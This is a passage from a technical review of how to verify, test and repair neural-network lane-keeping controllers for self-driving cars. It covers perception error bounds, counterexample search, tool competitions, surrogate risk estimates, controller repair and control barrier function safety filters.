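At 8.94 m/s with a wheelbase of 3.005 m, a steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 m in 1.85 seconds. A network passes if no choice of strengths can move its average steering over the lap more than 0.84 degrees from its steering on the clear images. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds to fit the failures they saw on the highway, so the arterial road is the fairer test.

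The clear-weather results are uninformative because the steering change is zero by definition. In the other conditions, the verifier's result matched the test drives in all six highway cases and in four of the six arterial cases. In the remaining two, it rejected a network that had driven safely. In one of the matching cases, the car's offset equaled the limit of 2.19 feet to two decimal places.

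An average over the whole lap is a weak safety criterion, however. The arterial lap has 133 test positions about 14 m apart. If the steering were wrong by 10 degrees at ten positions in a row and correct everywhere else, the average error would be 0.75 degrees and the network would pass, even though a 10-degree error would take the car out of its lane in about half a second. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging networks by their error on the worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well.

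Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the clear-weather network's failure on the arterial road lay between the test cases. At full strength, fog changed the network's average steering by 0.69 of the tolerance and low sun by 0.37, so a check of those two conditions alone would have approved it. The verifier found that the worst blends were at partial strength, where the change reached 1.01 times the tolerance for fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 times for low sun (s = 0.60).

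This explanation doesn't fit the test drives. The car left its lane in full-strength fog and full-strength low sun, where the average was within the tolerance. The criterion therefore missed these failures, and the intermediate blends can't have caused them because nobody had driven in those blends. The intermediate results may still point to real weaknesses, and Ghalan and colleagues plan to test them in closed loop. But a half-strength blend doesn't necessarily look like thinner fog or a slightly higher sun.

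The method also uses only positions along the route. It does not track how a set of offsets and headings changes from one step to the next, so passing the check does not establish a lane-boundary invariant.

### How large the images are

| Study | Task | Image size | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Taxiing | 8 × 16, grey | 128 |
| *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* | Lane-following | 8 × 16, grey | 128 |
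| Akinwande and colleagues | Braking | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| Ghalan and colleagues | Steering on a highway | 84 × 28, colour | 7,056 |
| Geng and colleagues | Braking | 96 × 96, grey | 9,216 |
| Estornell and colleagues | Pole-balancing and similar | 100 × 100, colour | 30,000 |

The simulated camera on Ghalan and colleagues' car produces colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, or 921,600 numbers each, before cropping and shrinking. The difficulty of verification depends on the number of unknowns behind each image as well as on its size. Estornell and colleagues can use the largest images partly because a few angles and positions determine every pixel.

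### From generated images to real ones

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof about generated images may not hold for real ones. Cai and colleagues accept this and present their method as a way to go beyond simulation and testing, not as a guarantee about real-world behavior.

One reply is to measure how closely the generated images match real ones. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* includes a theorem that if every real image differs from some generated image by at most a known amount, the verifier can let each generated image vary by that amount, and the safety result then covers the real system. The bound must hold for every image, from any position in any environment. The supporting experiment reports the average squared error on test images. This error shrinks as the generator gets more latent variables, which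 is encouraging, but a small average does not bound the worst-case error.

Pixel differences can also be misleading. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard fog formula that reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, with an R² of 0.848. But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so they abandoned the formula. Safety depends on how much the steering changes, which is closer to what Geng and colleagues measure.

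The proof for the small electric car could use a limit on how much steering differs between real and generated images. The starting box in that proof is invariant as long as the steering stays within 4 degrees of the Stanley law. If a verifier proved that an image-based network stays within 3 degrees of the law on every generated image, real images could change the steering by up to 1 more degree and the box would still be invariant.

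Conformal prediction, with each drive counted as one data point, could provide a limit of this kind. An engineer would drive an accurately tracked car, compare the network's steering on each camera image with its steering on an image generated for the same position, and record the largest difference on each drive. The confidence level in the Washington University study does not provide such a limit, because it accounts only for the random choice of starting states and depends on the generator being accurate.

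Comparisons with camera images offer some reassurance. Katz and colleagues simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions with X-Plane's images and again with generated ones, and the paths were similar. In Geng and colleagues' braking task, runs with real and generated images differed by 4.45% of the state range on average, only slightly less than the 5.26% for the GAN. In both studies, though, the "real" images come from a simulator. Of the driving studies here, only the one with the miniature city uses photographs from a physical camera.

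There is better evidence that world models can help find faults than that they can help prove there are none. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in a world model also occurred in a real system. If a generated image makes the car leave its lane, an engineer can put a real car in the same position on a closed track and see whether it steers the same way. A proof of safety can't be confirmed this way, because an engineer would have to test every image the camera might produce.

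## What to do when the proof fails

A proof can fail even when the car is safe. The remedy depends on whether the car can really leave its lane, the computed sets are too loose, the invariant is badly chosen, or the requirement forbids something harmless.

### Telling the causes apart

Most verifiers report where the proof broke down, as a state, a cell or a time step. The diagnosis can start there.

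| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Real departure | Search in simulation for a bad run that begins in the starting set | A run crosses the lane boundary |
| Loose enclosure | Split the cell and compute the bounds again | The bounds shrink and the violation disappears |
| Weak invariant | Follow the reported state forward | The car leaves the candidate set but stays in its lane |
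| Wrong requirement | Ask someone who knows the task to judge the reported run | The run breaks the formula but is harmless |

The last three all occurred in the small electric car example. Interval bounds allowed an offset of up to 0.60 m after one second, although the car never went beyond 0.10 m. The box with headings up to 10 degrees failed because a car turned to 10.15 degrees on its way back to the centre. Under the rule that V₃ must never rise, a half-degree perception error near the lane centre counted as a failure.

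For the first test, the run has to begin in the starting set. A car that is 1.99 m from the centre and points 60 degrees outward leaves its lane, but no run from the published starting box reaches that state. The fourth test detects only requirements that are too strict, because when a requirement is too lenient, the proof succeeds and nobody looks for a fault.

Simulation sometimes can't show whether a failed proof points to a real failure. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) simulated a two-dimensional car 1,000 times without a violation, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. They could not tell whether the simulations had missed a rare failure or the verifier's bounds were too loose. A thousand safe runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence.

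### Searching for a real departure

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures, because a run that stays in the lane gives no hint of where to look next. A search needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing. For the small car, a suitable score is the smallest distance to the boundary during the run:

score = smallest value of (2.0 m − |y|) over all time steps

A negative score means the car left its lane. The search program varies the starting state, the road's shape and the lighting to make the score as low as possible. Bayesian optimisation is a common method when each simulation takes a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then simulates next where the model's prediction is low or very uncertain.

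The faulty steering network from the earlier example copies the Stanley law except when the car is more than 1.0 m left of the centre. If the car starts parallel to the lane and 0.5 m left of the centre, the score is 1.5 m. From 0.9 m it is 1.1 m, and from 1.1 m it is negative. The falling scores lead the search toward the edge of the starting box, where the fault is. A pass-or-fail result would have been the same for the first two runs, so it would not have shown the search which way to go.

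*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* uses this kind of search to redesign a lane-keeping controller in the Webots simulator. The car starts within 0.4 m of the centre and 0.25 rad (14 degrees) of the lane direction, at 15 to 25 km/h. It must stay within 1 m of the centre, and it has four seconds to get within 0.3 m of the centre and 0.1 rad of the lane direction. A camera and a conventional vision program estimate the car's offset from the centre, while a compass and a map provide an accurate heading. The steering angle is p₁ times the heading error plus p₂ times the estimated offset.

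The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Choose gains that work with a simple model of perception, which at first has no errors.
2. Search the full simulation for runs that violate the requirement.
3. Group the perception errors from those runs into clusters, fit upper and lower limits to each cluster, and add them to the model.

The first gains were p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8. Bayesian optimisation found failures that uniformly random tests had not. Using data from only 11 failed runs, the procedure changed the gains to p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63, and the search found no more failures. A poster on the same study shows that this took five rounds.

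The ratio of the two gains explains the improvement. A 20 cm error in the estimated offset changes the heading that the controller aims for by 18 degrees with the first pair of gains and by 1.8 degrees with the final pair. But the final pair makes the controller more sensitive to heading errors. On a straight road, a constant heading error of one degree would shift the car by 1 cm with the first gains and 11 cm with the final ones. The study assumes an exact heading, so its search could not reveal this weakness.

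In the same study, a search also exposed a fault related to appearance. In the second task, a car had to brake for traffic cones beside a broken-down vehicle. After one correction, the car failed only when the vehicle and the cones had similar colours.

According to the study, finding no counterexample doesn't guarantee that none exists. The study's perception model also assumes zero error wherever no failed run has provided data, so a controller that is safe with the model may still fail elsewhere.

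### Competitions to find difficult roads

Researchers compare search programs in public competitions. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes the 2023 contest at SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing. Each program designs two-lane roads on a flat grass field in the simulator BeamNG.tech, and a lane-keeping system has to stay in the right-hand lane. A road must fit into a square of 200 by 200 units and must not cross itself or turn too sharply.

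The simulator reports the percentage of the car's body that is outside the lane. If the small electric car is 1.9 m wide, as assumed, and drives parallel to the lane with its front axle 1.2 m from the centre, the figure is 8%. At the 2.0 m limit of the research definition, it is 50%. This measure accounts for the bodywork, but it is zero for every run inside the lane, so it cannot replace the distance to the boundary as a guide for the search.

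The 2024 SBFT tool competition tested two lane-keeping systems. The road generator CRAG won, ahead of AmbieGenVAE and OptAngle (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024, *SBFT 2024 CPS Tool Competition Report*).

More recent contests use existing roads, because rerunning a large collection after every software change takes a lot of computing time. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) had already studied how to predict which roads are worth simulating. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools for selecting tests. In two 2026 contests, tools had to order the tests so that failures appear early. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) describes the one held at the SBFT workshop in April, and *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026)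 describes the other.

The organisers' slides, *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*, report 32,580 test cases and list measures such as the time to the first failure. Only one tool entered the SBFT contest in 2026, so the result is little evidence of which approach is best. Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026), in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*, rank roads by a failure probability predicted from their curvature, angles and length.

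These contests vary the road's shape but don't test worn paint or low sun. A failure on a tight bend may also mean the car took it too fast for its tyres, which is a speed-control problem. An engineer should therefore replay each failing road at a lower speed before changing the steering or perception.

### Estimating the probability of a departure

Once a search has found a failure, the next step is to estimate how often such failures occur. The search can't provide this estimate because it looks for bad cases on purpose. Monte Carlo simulation draws random conditions and counts the failures, but it needs a new camera image at every step of every run.

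Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *GAS*, reduce this cost with a surrogate, a quick approximation of the complete system. One of their test cases is a car that uses LaneNet and a pure pursuit controller. They build the surrogate in two stages:

1. At each of 121 states, run LaneNet on 350 simulated images and calculate the mean and spread of its percepts. Fit polynomials that predict these values for any state.
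2. Use the fitted values to draw random percepts, and approximate one full step of perception, steering and motion with a single fourth-degree polynomial.

The surrogate can then simulate 10,000 ten-second runs almost instantly. Collecting the 42,350 images took 3.3 hours for the straight road, compared with 6.8 hours for 1,000 ordinary simulations. On a bend with a 100 m radius, the times were 3.1 and 6.5 hours. If only the controller changes, the perception data remain valid and a new estimate takes seconds, so engineers can try many repairs.

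The safe region is the published starting box, 1.2 m and 15 degrees, so the estimate is the chance of leaving that box, not of leaving the lane. On the straight road, the estimates from the surrogate and from ordinary simulation were statistically indistinguishable at 97 of 100 time steps and typically differed by 0.1 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk, but not to show that a risk is as low as one in a million.

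The final positions agreed less well, with an average offset of 0.16 m in the surrogate and 0.08 m in the ordinary simulation. Joshi and colleagues explain that the two versions settle at slightly different points near the centre, where the car is in little danger.

A greater problem for real roads is that the surrogate draws a new perception error at every step. In the earlier calculation for the small car, errors that lasted ten seconds produced six times the sideways offset of independent ones. The surrogate could therefore greatly underestimate the risk from lasting errors, such as those caused by a long shadow or a badly mounted camera.

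### Retraining the network or restricting its use

The obvious repair for a learned controller is to add the failed cases to its training data and retrain it. This can remove the known failures, but it also changes the network's output in other states and may create new failures, so the proof has to be repeated for the whole starting set.

An alternative is to narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive. Suppose the small car's perception errors reach 0.3 m and 5 degrees when the sun is low, but only 0.3 m and 3 degrees otherwise. If the whole car must stay in its lane, the error budget allows only the second pair. Excluding low sun therefore lets the proof succeed without changing the software. The precision maps described earlier can show which positions and headings need attention.

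A restriction helps only if the car can detect when it applies. Software can calculate the sun's position from the time and the car's location, but it may not detect worn paint until the lane detector has made an error. The car also needs a safe way to stop or return control to a driver when conditions change.

### Changing only the cells that fail

The third option is to correct the controller only where verification failed. The faulty network in the search example steers 20 degrees too far left in one strip of the lane. A patch that adds 20 degrees of right steering in that strip restores the Stanley law without changing the steering elsewhere.

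A patch sometimes has to act earlier than the point where the violation appears. Suppose the small car points 45 degrees outward. Even at full lock toward the centre, its front axle moves another 7 cm outward before it turns back. If the axle is more than 1.93 m from the centre, the car is still inside its lane but certain to leave it. Such states form the losing set, and the patch has to change a steering command issued before the car enters that set.

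ReachECO, the repair method that Kresse and colleagues introduced, automates this search. It works with controllers that divide the states into cells and give one fixed command in each. The procedure is:

1. Compute the reachable set one step at a time until part of it might become unsafe.
2. Look for another command that keeps that part safe. If there is none, go back one step and look for a command there that allows a safe continuation.
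3. Combine the requirements from all the failures and choose one command per cell, staying close to the original controller.
4. Repeat the reachability computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

If the reachable set stops growing and contains no unsafe state, the repaired controller stays safe indefinitely in the model. The procedure can also end without an answer. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the procedure certifies is safe, provided the computed sets contain every possible motion.

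The tests of ReachECO covered adaptive cruise control, a docking task and a two-dimensional car, but no lane-keeping task. The table compares repair methods on cruise control. The program started with the set of states from which a collision was unavoidable in the first three rows, but with only the definition of a collision in the last two.

| Method | Proved safe | Time | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
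| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining, with the verifier BBReach | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining, with the verifier NCubeV | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO, less information | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Retraining with STLGym, less information | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

The NCubeV and STLGym rows are for a different type of network, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the table supports the argument that retraining changes far more than necessary. For the two-dimensional car, ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs had almost never visited several of these cells, so some of the changes may only have compensated for loose bounds.

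Lane-keeping at constant speed has only two state variables, so the method should be able to handle it. But the benchmarks give the controller exact measurements of the state. A lane-keeping version would have to include the perception error in each step, which makes the reachable sets larger and leaves fewer safe commands.

### Filtering the steering command

A repair before the journey begins requires a complete proof of the new controller. A run-time filter instead checks each command during the drive and changes it only if necessary. The filter uses the same control barrier condition as Xu and colleagues' motorway controller:

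rate of change of h ≥ −γh

For the left boundary of the small car's lane, let h be the distance from the front axle to the boundary:

h = W/2 + d

The cross-track error d is positive to the right, so h is zero at the left boundary. From the front-axle equation, h changes at the rate v_f sin(ψ − δ). The condition becomes

v_f sin(ψ − δ) ≥ −γh

Solving for the steering angle gives

δ ≤ ψ + arcsin(γh / v_f)

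This is an upper limit on how far left the car may steer. When γh is more than v_f, the limit disappears because the axle can't approach the boundary too fast. The right boundary gives a lower limit in the same way, and the filter moves any command outside the limits to the nearest permitted angle.

Suppose γ is 1 per second and the car is parallel to the lane, 1.7 m left of the centre. A faulty network commands 15 degrees to the left. The distance to the boundary is 0.3 m, so the filter limits the command to arcsin(0.3 / 2.8), or 6.1 degrees. After one step, the axle is 1.73 m from the centre, instead of 1.77 m without the filter, and the car points 1.0 degree to the left. The next limit is 5.5 − 1.0 = 4.5 degrees. In the discrete model, the axle can cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each step, so it never crosses the boundary.

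This works only while the car can steer as sharply as the limit requires. A car 1.7 m from the centre and pointed 60 degrees outward would need 54 degrees of right steering to satisfy the filter, but the wheels turn only 35 degrees. A second barrier therefore has to keep the heading within 35 degrees of the lane direction. With γ = 1 per second, the small car can always satisfy both conditions within its steering range.

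The calculation is less direct for the rear axle, whose distance to the left boundary changes at the rate −v_r sin θ, whatever the steering angle. One solution is to treat the first condition as a new barrier:

h₂ = γh − v_r sin θ

The rate of change of h₂ does depend on the steering angle, because steering changes θ. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions for the Safe Navigation* (2025) uses another construction for the rear-axle model. In its example, a conventional controller follows a lane and the filter steers the car around an obstacle. The filter enforces the distance to the obstacle, not the lane boundary.

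### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter can make driving worse if its equations don't match the car. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested filters on a simulated 1/10-scale racing car whose tyres can lose grip. A filter based on a kinematic model was unsafe in 29% to 35% of runs. A learned filter avoided this problem at 3.5 m/s, but at 6 m/s the front tyres reached their limit and the filter steered the car into the wall. A filter that considers only the next step can't correct this, because the car has to slow down or turn earlier.

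Other filters intervene when they don't need to. Some guarantee safety by keeping a backup manoeuvre available, such as moving to an empty lane. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of these in a highway simulation at 10 m/s. The car's own lane is clear, but another vehicle is moving in the next lane. Two filters trigger a lane change because they check the planned path only a short distance ahead. The third, called gatekeeper, checks more of the path and lets the car stay in its lane.

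### Barrier functions learned from expert driving

A barrier function is hard to design by hand for a car with more state variables, so researchers have tried to learn one from examples of safe driving. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) does this for systems with known equations and exactly known states. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to account for errors in the vehicle model and in perception, and tests it on lane-keeping in CARLA.

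The expert was a conventional controller with exact knowledge of the car's state. The barrier function is a neural network with two layers of 32 and 16 neurons. Training pushes its value above zero at the expert's typical states and below zero at the edge of the recorded data, and also requires the expert's steering commands to satisfy the barrier condition.

The learned safe set depends on where the expert drove, not on where the lane lines are. An expert who always stays near the centre provides no examples of recovering from the edge. Lindemann and colleagues recommend demonstrations that show how to move away from unsafe states.

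With exact states, the learned controller drove on both the training course and a new one, but one run on the new course ended in a collision. In a second version, a neural network estimated the offset from camera images, but the heading and speed were still exact. The gap between the learned controller and the expert was larger in this version.

The collision is consistent with the method's theorem, which requires densely spaced data and limits on how fast the learned function can change. The training program only approximates these conditions, and the published procedure accepts a function when they are "satisfactorily" met. A guarantee would require verifying the finished network with the methods used for steering networks.

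In *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-Based End-to-End Driving Policies*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) build a related function, a control Lyapunov function, into a network that steers from images. The function is meant to provide stability rather than keep the car within a fixed safe set. They tested the network in simulation and on a full-scale car.

### When the filter relies on the same perception

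A filter can't correct a perception error that it shares with the controller. In the worked step, suppose perception places the car 1.2 m left of the centre when it is actually 1.7 m left. The filter calculates that the boundary is 0.8 m away and allows up to 16.6 degrees of left steering, so the faulty 15-degree command passes unchanged. If the error persists, the filter can let the car move up to 2.5 m from the centre, which is half a metre outside the lane.

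Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, deal with this by adding a margin based on the largest possible error. For the small car, with distance errors up to E_d and angle errors up to E_ψ, the limit for the left boundary becomes

δ ≤ perceived ψ − E_ψ + arcsin(γ(perceived h − E_d) / v_f)

With errors of up to 0.3 m in position and 5 degrees in heading, a car that seems to be parallel to the lane and 1.7 m left of the centre must now steer at least 5 degrees to the right. The filter also intervenes earlier. It overrides a command for straight wheels once a seemingly parallel car appears more than 1.46 m from the centre.

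If the error limits are too large, no steering angle may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues note that programs often allow a violation at a high penalty so that the calculation always gives an answer. The guarantee does not hold when the program uses that allowance. Their method also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state, which is not true if snow hides the lane lines.

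A separate sensor would avoid some shared errors. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) bases its steering filter on lidar distances to the surrounding walls, without estimating the car's position. The filter offers only a local guarantee at each instant, not an invariant. The approach is also harder to apply to a road, because distance measurements alone can't locate a flat painted line.
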